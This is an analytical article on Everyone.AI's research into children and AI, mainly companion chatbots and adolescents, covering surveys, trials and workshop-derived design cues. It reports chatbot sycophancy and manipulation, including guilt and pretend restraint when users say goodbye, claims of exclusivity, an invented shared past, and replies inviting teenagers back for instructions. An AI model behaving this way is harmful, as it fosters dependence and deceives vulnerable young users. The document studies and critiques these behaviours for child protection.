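# Grégory Renard and Everyone.AI on child-safe AI design and companion chatbots

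## Who Renard and Everyone.AI are, and their first report on children and AI (2024)

Grégory Renard is an AI engineer and the board president of Everyone.AI, a nonprofit focused on how AI affects children's cognitive, emotional and social development. It publishes research reports, trains parents and teachers, and advises companies and governments on AI products that minors use. Its first report, from May 2024, covered television, video games, virtual reality, school software and voice assistants, with only a few pages on chatbots that act as friends. Those chatbots have since become a public issue of their own. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service reports in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026) that their use has risen sharply, particularly among young people, and that very few countries have proposed laws to regulate them.

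A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or used as a friend, partner or confidant. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, which Firmino and Vosloo (2025) wrote for UNICEF, describes apps that offer chatbots as friends, emotional support and even romantic or therapeutic partners. *The Rise of AI Companions*, from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, distinguishes companion products such as Character.ai from general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. In practice the categories overlap, since a lonely 14-year-old can confide in either kind.

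Anthropomorphism means attributing feelings, intentions or other human qualities to something that is not human. A child who believes the kitchen voice assistant gets lonely at night is anthropomorphising it. A parasocial relationship is a bond that feels social to one side but that the other side cannot return. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term in 1956 to describe how audiences become attached to television and radio performers. Chatbots are an odd case because, unlike newsreaders, they answer.

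### What Renard has said himself, and who speaks for Everyone.AI

Most of what connects Renard's career to this subject comes from one appendix entry in Everyone.AI's first report, *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era* (Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty, 2024), which lists him among the experts consulted. According to the entry, he has more than 20 years of experience in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) and "frugal AI", meaning systems that need little data and computing power. The entry also lists talks at TEDx, Stanford and UC Berkeley, a 2022 AI award, and a role as co-initiator of "AI4Humanity for France". That name closely resembles AI for Humanity, the name of the national AI strategy that President Emmanuel Macron presented in 2018, but the entry doesn't include any detail about what Renard did as co-initiator.

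The award came from the Frontier Development Lab (FDL), which *Learnings from Frontier Development Lab and SpaceML* (2020) describes as an international AI accelerator for NASA and the European Space Agency, with partners including Google, Nvidia and the SETI Institute. George Mason University's *Dr. Anamaria Berea Receives Prestigious FDL Award* mentions an FDL Award of Merit for outstanding contributions to AI for space exploration and humanity, which may or may not be the award Renard received. Either way, Renard's award recognises work on AI, and nothing in the entry suggests he has a background in child development.

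Searches in English and French found no talk, interview or post in which Renard discusses children or companion chatbots, though some may exist. The closest thing to a text of his own is a citation of "Renard et al., 2018" by Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty in their discussion of the Holberton-Turing Oath (which they misspell "Humberton"), a pledge for AI developers modeled on the Hippocratic oath. They remark that nobody yet enforces such oaths. Renard's documented roles are president, consulted expert and reviewer of the draft. But Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty pool what the experts told them and attribute no forecast or opinion to anyone by name, so calling the report's conclusions Renard's views would be a guess.

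Everyone.AI says on its page at the donation platform Benevity, *everyone.AI INC*, that its mission is to anticipate the opportunities and risks of AI for children's development and to educate people about them. It addresses regulators, companies, parents and educators, and names Renard as board president and as one of the AI experts behind the 2024 report. It uses the word "children" loosely, setting its age range at 0 to 25 in its project summary for the Paris Peace Forum's *Beneficial AI for Children* (2025).

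Mathilde Cerioli and Anne-Sophie Seret most often speak for Everyone.AI in public. Cerioli, who publishes her research as Neugnot-Cerioli, is the chief scientist. She has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and a master's degree in psychology, according to Seton Hall Law's *Mathilde Cerioli*, and the OECD's *Mathilde Cerioli* lists her as a cofounder. Seret is the executive director. She also runs the programme of iRAISE, the international alliance on AI and children, according to *Anne-Sophie Seret* from the education forum WISE.

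Cerioli and Seret presented the 2024 report with the chief learning officer, the speech therapist Céline Malvoisin, at an event listed in French Morning's *The Future of Child Development in the AI Era*. Cerioli and Seret also spoke at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in a talk that the parenting podcast Génération Parents later broadcast as *Intelligence artificielle*. In June 2026, Cerioli took part in an event on young people's wellbeing, and OpenAI posted a replay, *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026). Renard is not listed as a speaker at any of these events.

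### How the 2024 report came about

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty first interviewed AI and product specialists about how AI was likely to enter children's lives. They then reviewed published research on child development, and on children and technology, to judge how this might affect children.

The interviews are hard to assess because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The number of experts is 15 in the abstract, 16 in the main text and 14 in the appendix. The interviews averaged 105.4 minutes and totalled 14 hours and 3 minutes, which works out at eight interviews. Perhaps some experts contributed in other ways, or one of the figures is wrong. Of the 14 people named in the appendix, nine work in AI and technology and five are listed under child development, including a product design leader at the online-course company Udemy. Renard was both an interviewed expert and the president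 of the organisation that published the report. None of this is scandalous for a young nonprofit's first report, and its two authors acknowledge that their sample was small and not random and that their literature review was not systematic. Still, the interviews are best read as a source of topics, with the evidence coming from the studies the report cites.

### Why the first 25 years

Everything else in the report depends on the claim that the brain keeps developing until about 25 and that a child's surroundings shape how. As Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty describe it, neurons first multiply, mostly before birth. Connections between them (synapses) then form in great numbers, peaking around age three. After that, the brain prunes connections it uses little, and a fatty sheath called myelin grows around nerve fibres and speeds up their signals, a process that continues into early adulthood.

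Experience shapes brain development in two ways. Some brain systems need an input that nearly every child gets. Infants born with cataracts lack normal visual input in their first months and can have lasting visual deficits even after surgeons restore their sight. Other systems depend on what a particular child does, such as playing an instrument or speaking a second language, and the two authors expect AI to matter most for these. They also describe sensitive periods, when the brain picks up a skill unusually fast. Children in orphanages who moved to a richer environment before age two later had higher IQ scores than those who did not. People who start learning a second language after about 17 rarely reach native fluency.

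This is standard developmental science, and it gives good grounds for expecting AI to affect children differently from adults, but much weaker grounds for any particular forecast. The ages in these examples run from the first months of life for vision to about 17 for a second language, so "0 to 25" covers several different windows. The two authors seem to recognize this, since their practical proposals for governments cover people under 18, not under 25. Nobody has shown that a window exists for, say, learning to disagree with a friend. Extreme deprivation in an orphanage is also very different from a teenager spending an hour a day with a chatbot. The two authors connect these cases through displacement, meaning that time with a device takes time away from something else the child needed. Whether that happens depends on what the device replaces.

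### What changes with age

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty come close to saying that screens teach children under three nothing. Toddlers seldom learn from video, and they need a caregiver who responds to what they do. In one experiment, two-year-olds copied a robot's actions only if the robot had first made eye contact. One long-term study linked each additional hour of television at age two to 7% less classroom engagement and 6% lower maths proficiency in fourth grade. This is a correlation, and families who watch more television also differ in other ways.

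Children from about three to six who cannot yet read can now ask questions of a talking machine. But children under five often ask things a machine cannot know, such as where they left a toy. They also copy a robot's actions, even pointless ones, as they do with people. After five, children tend to prefer a technological source over a human one, and the two authors wonder whether they keep trusting it after it has been wrong, as adults sometimes do. Young children also don't fully grasp what others can know, so a child might take a machine's advice on a quarrel without realising that it has heard only one side.

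In adolescence, the concern shifts to self-control. The brain's reward system matures earlier than the regions that restrain impulses, so adolescents who reason well in calm conditions make riskier choices when a reward is available. Depression also becomes more common at this age, and social life gets more complicated. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty infer that products built around quick rewards have a stronger pull on a 14-year-old than on an adult.

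Their evidence on social skills and emotional life is thin, and they mostly say so. The claim that children become ruder after ordering voice assistants about rests on anecdotes. The studies of strong attachment to chatbots involve adults, some of whom put the chatbot's supposed needs before their own. For children, they cite work showing close bonds with voice assistants like Alexa, which could barely hold a conversation at the time. They then reason by analogy that a child whose social robot breaks might grieve as for a pet, and that people grieve more for a pet the more they had anthropomorphised it. In 2024 this was still only a hypothesis, though a sensible one.

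They also credit AI with substantial benefits. Children learned and remembered more from science programmes in which a character asked questions and an AI system responded to the children's answers, and the two authors think the same method could widen young children's vocabulary. Robots have helped autistic children practise social skills, although no randomised trial had tested this with other children. Speech and image recognition gives people who cannot see or hear well access to books, lessons and conversation. AI can also give every pupil immediate, specific feedback, which teachers rarely have time to do.

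### Does AI help children learn?

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty expect an adaptive system to help only when it scaffolds learning, meaning that it leads the learner to do the thinking, "without providing excessive assistance". In 2024 they worried mainly about games and prizes. Makers of educational apps often measure success by time spent in the app, and points and badges can shift a pupil's motivation from the subject to the reward. In one comparison they cite, students in a course with such features lost motivation over time and scored lower in the final exam than students in an ordinary course. They say little about pupils who simply get the answer from a chatbot, though their warning about excessive assistance covers that case.

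Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested almost exactly that case in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). In autumn 2023 they ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey, randomly assigning whole classes to three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic and the students practised problems on it, then sat an exam on similar problems without books, laptops or AI. During practice, the control group had only the textbook and notes, the second group had a standard GPT-4 chat interface, and the third had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

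| Group | Grades during practice, against the control group | Grades in the exam without AI, against the control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GPT-4 chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 tutor with hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it and worse than everyone else once it was gone. Bastani and colleagues found that many had relied on it for solutions. These students did not notice that they had learned less, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a product teaches.

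The result supports the condition about scaffolding, and it supports even more strongly the recommendation to judge products by learning rather than use. It gives less support to the hope that AI can serve as a personal tutor, because the hint-giving version more than doubled practice grades but produced no exam gain over a textbook. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas plain GPT-4 got the right answer only about half the time. The two chatbots therefore differed in accuracy as well as teaching style, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effects. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, which removes the accuracy problem but probably makes copying more tempting. The exams came directly after practice, so they provide little evidence of what students retained months later.

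A newer trial is more encouraging. Google and the British maths platform Eedi, in *AI Tutoring Can Safely and Effectively Support Students* (2025), worked with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Google's LearnLM model drafted the tutor's messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about three quarters with little or no editing. Pupils with this help solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone. The trial was small, Google has an interest in the outcome, and no pupil used the model unsupervised. Still, the trial measured whether learning carried over to new problems, and found a gain where Bastani and colleagues had found none. Together, the two studies show at most that a chatbot that hands out answers can harm learning, and that a carefully built and supervised one can probably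 help.

### Attention

The evidence on chatbots and attention is thinner. Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty cite a fair number of studies, but these concern phones, games and social media. Adolescents who use social media heavily tend to have weaker attentional control. Notifications during a maths task reduced 15-year-olds' speed and accuracy more than adults'. In one study, after three months with their first smartphone, people became more inclined to take a small reward now over a larger one later. Screens can also affect attention through sleep. In an intervention with more than 500 adolescents, those who stopped using screens after 9 p.m. slept longer and were more alert in the daytime.

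It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. The findings on sleep probably do, since a late-night conversation can keep someone awake just as a video feed can. The notification studies apply less well to homework chatbots, which mostly send messages only in reply to the student, but a companion app that sends messages to draw the user back is closer to social media. In the heavily publicised *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT than in people who wrote unaided. But the 54 participants were adults, and the study measured brain activity during one kind of task, not the capacity to concentrate afterwards, so it does not show how chatbots affect children's attention. In November 2026 the French journalist Colombain (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle générative*,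 opened an article on a new French report by calling the risks of generative AI for children and adolescents still poorly known.

### What the report recommends

Because so much is uncertain, Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty ask for caution and more research. They want an international panel of experts from many fields, like the IPCC for climate, and funding for studies of short- and long-term effects.

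They recommend that developers ship products with parental controls already on, so that an adult has to unlock features. Products should filter content by age, change their interface as the child grows, have as few addictive features as possible and encourage breaks. Companies that advertise a benefit should prove it in randomised controlled trials, and educational software should aim at knowledge gained rather than minutes spent. These last two recommendations have held up best. The Turkish experiment illustrates why, since a company that looked only at the practice sessions would have concluded that both chatbots were a success.

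To help parents and teachers, they propose age ratings like those for films, AI training for teachers, and courses on what AI can and cannot do. They do not expect education to be enough. Even adolescents who understand privacy tend to choose an immediate reward over avoiding an uncertain later risk, and parents often know less about a new technology than their children do.

Neugnot-Cerioli and Muss Laurenty ask the most of governments. They want the risk levels in the EU's AI Act adapted to children, arguing that an application that poses minimal risk to an adult may pose more to a child. They want digital products for young people tested as strictly as physical ones, including for developmental and psychological effects. They would also raise the age in the rules on collecting minors' data from 13 to 15 and extend those rules to whatever a child tells an AI agent. It is not obvious why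 they chose 15, since the privacy research they cite describes gradual improvement through childhood, with no threshold at that age.

In 2024 they gave designers little advice about chatbots themselves, other than to filter AI agents' content for children by age and to let users opt out of the agents in an application. They called for multidisciplinary committees to decide at what ages children should use conversational AI and for what purposes, considering that children imitate their social partners, anthropomorphise machines and grow attached to them.

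## Why companion chatbots became the main concern (2025)

By late 2025 Everyone.AI had itself taken up the question instead of leaving it to committees, and had narrowed it to users aged 13 to 18 and chatbots that talk like a friend. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains the reasoning. It lists Renard among 21 contributors but does not attribute any particular idea to him.

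The focus began to narrow during conversations with AI companies, whose product teams kept raising the same problems: how human a chatbot's persona should be, how often it should remind users that it is not a person, whether to limit the length of conversations, and what to do when someone mentions suicide. Neugnot-Cerioli concluded that most of these problems were about where support ends and undue emotional influence begins. Users over 13 emerged as the group to address first, because 13 is often the minimum age for using a chatbot unsupervised. The age range therefore comes from terms of service and child-protection rules at least as much as from brain science. Neugnot-Cerioli calls it essential to adapt the work to younger children.

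At the OpenAI event in June 2026, Cerioli recalled that two years earlier parents and teachers had mainly worried about homework cheating, and that surveys did not ask about companionship. She said the experts she was consulting at the time kept predicting that emotional reliance would be the next big problem in teenage mental health. Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or approval so much that it displaces other people or one's own judgement. Little of what she says they predicted appears in the 2024 report.

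### How many teenagers use chatbots as company

Neugnot-Cerioli relies mainly on three surveys from 2025. The Pew Research Center found that about two-thirds of US teenagers use AI chatbots and around three in ten use them daily, with ChatGPT (59%) far ahead of Google's Gemini (23%) and Meta AI (20%). The British online-safety group Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 64% had used a chatbot, mostly for schoolwork and information. But 35% said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among children with special educational needs or a condition that requires professional help.

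The most quoted figures come from a Common Sense Media survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. It found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion, over half used one at least a few times a month, and about a third used them for social interaction and relationships. The survey sampled 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 (Robb, *AI Companions Presentation*). *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) explains that the 72% rests on a broad definition, which covers ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about their day. The third who use companions socially are closer to what worries Everyone.AI.

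Cerioli recently gave a higher figure. At the OpenAI event, she said that at least half of teenagers now use AI for companionship once in a while, but she did not name a survey. She may have been referring to newer data, or to the half of teenagers who regularly used companions in 2025 for any purpose.

### The argument from friction

The 2024 report made a point about rewards and self-control, and Neugnot-Cerioli adds that adolescents turn from their parents towards their peers, whose reactions start to matter a great deal. Much of what peers offer is unpleasant, such as disagreement, embarrassment, rejection and quarrels that someone has to patch up. She considers this social friction useful. When a friend reacts differently from what a teenager expected, the mismatch (a "prediction error" in learning research) prompts the teenager to revise an assumption and behave differently next time.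 She explained this more plainly in Pixel Parenting's *Why Kids Bond With an AI Companion, and How to Approach It* (2026), where she called the friction "a feature of development". She said that teenagers are blunt, so a friend who hates something you do will tell you, and you learn to stop.

A chatbot offers much less of it. It answers at any hour and tends towards hyper-agreeableness, also called sycophancy, which means agreeing with and approving of the user whatever they say. In Cerioli's example, one teenager asks a chatbot why a friend did something, and another says that the friend always does it and isn't a good friend. The chatbot may simply agree with the second teenager. Cerioli doesn't object to a teenager asking for three ways to handle a quarrel and then trying one, but she worries about a teenager who runs every text message past ChatGPT before sending it. Even when a chatbot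 gives better advice than a parent would, the parent can miss a chance to find out what is going on in the child's life.

Recommendation systems on social media treat likes and watch time as signs of value. Neugnot-Cerioli expects a chatbot company that does the same to end up rewarding warmth and agreement, because these bring users back. She also describes how this can happen without a commercial motive. Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers is better, and people tend to pick the one that sounds more social. She doesn't accuse developers of intending the result.

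These steps are not equally well supported. Psychologists have good evidence that adolescents learn from social feedback, and agreeable chatbots are easy to find. The incentive is plausible, but Neugnot-Cerioli argues for it by analogy and has no internal company data. Displacement is the most doubtful step, because a chatbot reduces the friction in a teenager's life only if it replaces other people. A teenager who argues with friends all day and talks to a chatbot at night may lose sleep but none of that friction. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot even adds some friction if the teenager then has the conversation.

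### Why the product label matters less than the pattern

Everyone.AI is also concerned about apps that are not sold as companions. Neugnot-Cerioli writes that a general chatbot "can become a companion in private", and that a product made for teenagers can drift into intimacy if its default settings reward frequent use, agreement and attachment. Cerioli worries less about two hours of being quizzed on an essay than about fifteen minutes a day spent unloading every feeling.

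The usage figures support this. ChatGPT leads in both the American and the British survey. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that a third of the UK adults they surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose systems (68%) were far more common than purpose-built companions (5%).

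Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* rates the whole category of companion chatbots as an unacceptable risk and concludes that nobody under 18 should use them. A rule based on that category would be much easier to enforce, since a regulator can list the apps, but it wouldn't cover ChatGPT, the chatbot most teenagers use. Everyone.AI's approach covers ChatGPT too, but it requires defining and detecting a bad pattern. Cerioli still gives labels some weight. When a toy is marketed on its box as a child's "new best friend", she takes that as a reason not to buy it.

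### Manipulation, and the trouble with measuring it

Neugnot-Cerioli uses "manipulation" to describe several ways a chatbot can exploit a bond with a user. It can claim exclusivity by suggesting that only it understands the user, encourage secrecy, steer a teenager away from human help or apply emotional pressure. It can also keep the user in an approval loop, where each exchange confirms what they already thought. Pilyoung Kim, the psychologist who led the experiment with adolescents described below, gave Axios' *AI companions* (2025) an example that combines several of these: "I understand better than your brother ... talk to me." Neugnot-Cerioli treats manipulation as an issue of children's rights to freedom of thought and freedom from exploitation, because the product's operator can profit from emotional reliance.

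She also admits that manipulation is "still hard to operationalize" when it happens in a personal conversation rather than in something like an advert. Unlike an advert, which anyone can look at, a chat is private and tailored to one person. "I'm here for you" may be kind in one conversation and manipulative in another.

Manipulation is easier to detect when a user says goodbye, because the user has made clear what they want. *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, an audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), examined six major companion apps and found that five responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt, fear of missing out or pretend physical restraint. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a general-population sample. Approval loops are harder to test because they have no such clear moment. *From Reliance to Overreliance*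 (2026) tries to classify relational risks in real companion chats, and counts 25 cases in which emotional dependence occurred together with relational harm. But this count can't distinguish replies that deepened someone's dependence from replies that only comforted someone who was already dependent.

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models over 30 simulated days with simulated users from early childhood to age 29, and scored each day for safety. Short tests overestimated safety most for users aged 14 to 18, which fits Everyone.AI's emphasis on patterns over single replies. Other results fit less well, since emotional dependence tended to appear early and the models' average safety scores were higher for adolescents (3.17 out of 4) than for people aged 19 to 29 (2.64). The study measured how models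 treat scripted characters, so it can't show how real people develop.

### Do teenagers prefer the friendlier chatbot?

Kim and colleagues ran the one experiment here that involved adolescents. In this preregistered online study (they fixed the plan in advance), 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and a parent of each read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that a project group ignored their ideas. The "relational" chatbot says that it cares and is always there to listen. The "transparent" one mentions that AI doesn't have feelings and talks about what students in general experience. Both encourage the student to speak to the group again, so even the relational chatbot encourages the student to face some friction.

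| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or, like 27 of the adolescents, did not want to chat with either chatbot. On five-point scales, adolescents found the relational chatbot more human-like (4.03 versus 3.30), emotionally closer (3.62 versus 2.83) and somewhat more trustworthy (3.95 versus 3.64). The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant.

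Since everyone read both conversations and Kim and colleagues randomised the order, the conversations very likely caused the differences in ratings. It is harder to tell which feature was responsible, because the student's lines are not identical and the transparent chatbot is rather stiff. Adolescents may have liked the other chatbot's claims to care, or just its warmer tone.

The result that Everyone.AI relies on most is only a correlation. Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9). They also reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress, but symptoms of depression did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues call the first group socially and emotionally vulnerable, but its scores are close to average, since these scales have a mean of 50 and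 a standard deviation of 10. The group also made up two-thirds of the sample, so it could hardly be unusually vulnerable.

Nobody in this study talked to a chatbot, so it shows attraction but doesn't test reliance. The participants also overlap only partly with the 13-to-18 group. Neugnot-Cerioli counts the study among recent work that "independently" supports her premises. That word is a little generous, because Kim spoke at Everyone.AI's workshop and is listed among her contributors.

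### Does the bond grow, and does it do harm?

Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of one of Meta's Llama models, ranging from cold and formal to highly relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version used humour, simulated emotion and claimed to have had life experiences. They randomly assigned each person to a version, to personal or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats.

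The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. But they increased attachment. Over the month, people using them felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points), and this gap widened. They also wanted AI companionship in future more (by 5.8 points) and were more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than a tool (by 14.5 points). Attachment peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of 0.5, where the maximum was 1, and the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

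This is the best evidence for Everyone.AI's worry about incentives. A company that asks people which reply they like after one conversation will overrate the friendly version, because that is when its appeal is greatest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking, by almost a point per year on a ten-point scale. The trend doesn't explain why developers built them that way.

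The same trial found much weaker evidence of harm. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. Neugnot-Cerioli's summary of the trial reports the attachment but omits this result. Participants were also randomly assigned to personal or political conversations, and the personal ones led to very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for a month were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to it at the end as people who had talked to it only once. They did not randomise who went into which group, so that comparison is suggestive at most.

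*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how participants talked to the chatbot and what they talked about, and these assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes. Participants who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. They chose how much time to spend, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Neugnot-Cerioli correctly describes this as an association, but uses it to support the stronger claim that repeated use can shift people towards dependence.

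A smaller trial tested displacement more directly. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days, and found that the chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

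I expect attachment to grow in adolescents too, though nobody can estimate by how much from adult data. The reassuring results apply less well to adolescents. Adults already have most of the social skills that the friction argument is about, and a few minutes a day for a month would hardly erode them. For the same reason, these trials can't confirm the argument either. A proper test would follow teenagers for much longer and measure how they handle disagreement and repair friendships, which none of these studies did.

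### What isolated teenagers may gain

Neugnot-Cerioli expects chatbots to benefit teenagers who are socially anxious, isolated or without an adult they trust, by helping them put a worry into words or practise saying something difficult. She cites a meta-analysis in which conversational agents reduced depression and distress in some settings, though the trials were short and their results varied widely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 90% of students who used a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, and suggests that such apps may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the app helps them.

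Teenagers describe the benefits of AI companions more often than parents do. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. Emotional support came up as a benefit in 27% of posts from teenagers' forums and 5% of those from parents' forums, while sexual content came up as a risk in 6% and 47% respectively. Teenagers also raised risks, most often attachment and dependence (19%). The parents' figures are based on only 139 posts, and Reddit users are not representative of teenagers or parents in general. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), another analysis of Reddit discussions, describes chatbots' constant availability as both a source of support and a reason why a chatbot may become the preferred place for comfort.

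Cerioli told Pixel Parenting about a young woman who had once spent 20 hours of a weekend talking to an AI companion and then quit. She knew it wasn't human, but she had told it things no one else knew about her, and she grieved for it. She was too ashamed to tell anyone.

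## The design rules and how they were worked out (2025–2026)

The product teams that drew Everyone.AI into this subject asked about personas, reminders and time limits. They also asked when a chatbot should refuse or deflect a request, and when it should give an answer instead of helping the user reason it through. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) writes in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* that her team spent about six months on these questions, consulting experts and then holding a two-day workshop called the iRAISE Lab.

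The experts work in fields such as adolescent development, mental health, education, children's rights and online safety. An appendix names 17 of them, including Sonia Livingstone, a media professor at the London School of Economics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Renard is not one of the 17. Neugnot-Cerioli adds that the listed experts do not necessarily endorse her conclusions.

The experts shared many of the companies' worries, especially about chatbots that approve of everything or get emotionally intimate for no particular purpose. They also objected to treating wellbeing as a narrow clinical measure. They saw it as a person's capacity to do things such as tolerate frustration, think independently and learn social norms from sometimes raw feedback. By that definition, a teenager could enjoy every conversation with a chatbot, show no symptoms of depression and still be worse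 off. Capacity is much harder to measure than satisfaction or symptoms, and nobody in the project tried to measure it.

### Inside the iRAISE Lab

The Lab brought together product, safety and design staff from AI companies, nonprofits that work with young people, and academic researchers in autumn 2025. Neugnot-Cerioli doesn't say how many people attended or which companies sent staff.

It began with talks by Polina Lulu of the group Youth Voices on young people's views and rights, Kim on how adolescents process emotions and use chatbots, the Harvard education researcher Ying Xu on AI companions and mental health, and Cerioli on anthropomorphism. Small groups then worked on messages a teenager might send to a chatbot, for example about homework or a quarrel with a friend. They wrote possible replies and compared them side by side. At the end, the participants worked out where they agreed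 and which questions needed more evidence.

Starting with talks made sense for such a mixed group, but it made the later agreement less informative. Participants had just heard several experts explain the risks of human-like chatbots, and Everyone.AI had already drafted the categories they would use. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had judged the replies separately and before the talks.

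The team also took its approach to the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025, where participants from the French government, OpenAI, Google, Orange, UNICEF and other organisations discussed whether it would work in different countries. They liked having rules for a model's behaviour that were grounded in children's rights. But the discussion also showed that Western assumptions about adolescence and autonomy do not automatically hold elsewhere. Neugnot-Cerioli concedes that too few governments took part to claim global coverage, and that young people do not yet have a regular role in the method or the decisions.

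### Human-likeness as a set of cues

The central idea is that "anthropomorphism is assembled". A chatbot comes to seem like a person through many cues, and the developer can strengthen or weaken each one rather than making a single choice between human-like and machine-like.

Neugnot-Cerioli uses a 2007 theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo to explain why people respond to such cues. People know humans best, so they use that knowledge to make sense of other things. They also want to explain what things do, and they want company. A fluent chatbot triggers all three tendencies, even in users who know it is a chatbot. Many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time.

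A reminder that the chatbot is an AI may therefore achieve little by itself. At the OpenAI event in June 2026, Cerioli read out a chatbot's reply to a teenager who had called it a best friend. The chatbot said it was an AI system and could not experience friendship quite as humans do, then said it truly enjoyed their conversations and would always be there. Cerioli couldn't remember which model had produced the reply, but said they all do much the same.

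For the Lab, the team sorted the cues into three draft categories:

- Anthropomorphic cues suggest an inner life, a body or other human qualities. Examples are "I'm sad", "I want to help" and claims to feel physical sensations.
- Relational cues make the chatbot part of the teenager's social world. It may call itself a friend, invent a past that the two have in common, or keep the conversation between them when it could point to other people.
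- Feedback dynamics are the ways a chatbot handles disagreement, judgement and approval. It can help the teenager think, or it can simply reward them with praise.

The groups tried out twelve behaviours at low and high intensity. This helps a designer more than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" because it shows what to change.

### The jealous best friend

In the example that Neugnot-Cerioli prints in full, a teenager has had a fight with a best friend, who gets jealous when the teenager talks to other friends. The groups were supposed to keep the practical advice the same and vary only the cues.

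| Part of the reply | Lower intensity | Higher intensity | Draft category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Goes straight to the advice | "I'm really sorry, that hurts" | Anthropomorphic |
| Shared past | None | Claims to have gone through jealousy in friendships "at your age" | Relational |
| Closeness | None | "I'm here with you" | Relational |
| Main advice | Talk when you are both calm, with a suggested script, and set a boundary if it keeps happening | Nearly identical | None |
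| What to do next | Talk to a trusted adult if you feel stuck | Tell the chatbot what the friend says, and "we'll plan what you send" | Relational |

In the discussions, participants consistently saw the higher-intensity replies as riskier, even when the advice was sound. Here, the shared past is false, since no chatbot has ever been the teenager's age. The last line matters more because it invites the teenager to come back for instructions after every message from the friend. Cerioli has the same worry about teenagers who run all their texts past ChatGPT.

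But the higher-intensity reply never mentions an adult, although Neugnot-Cerioli calls the comparison a controlled test and writes that both replies point to trusted support if needed. The advice changed along with the tone, so nobody can tell whether participants were reacting to the sympathy, the invented past or the missing adult. Changing one cue at a time would have separated these. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, the closest thing to a proper test of such pairs, has the same weakness.

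Both replies also accept the teenager's side of the story. They offer the same script, in which the teenager asks for a solution "without controlling who I talk to", although the teenager had mentioned only jealousy. Another friend might have asked whether the jealous friend felt left out. So even the lower-intensity reply leaves out some of the social friction that Everyone.AI wants to preserve.

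### Why the categories changed

The exercise showed that the feedback dynamics category was too broad to rate reliably. "You handled that well" can be encouragement, agreement or flattery, and it can also lead into a question that makes the teenager think. If all of these go into one category, a good tutor and a sycophant can end up with similar scores.

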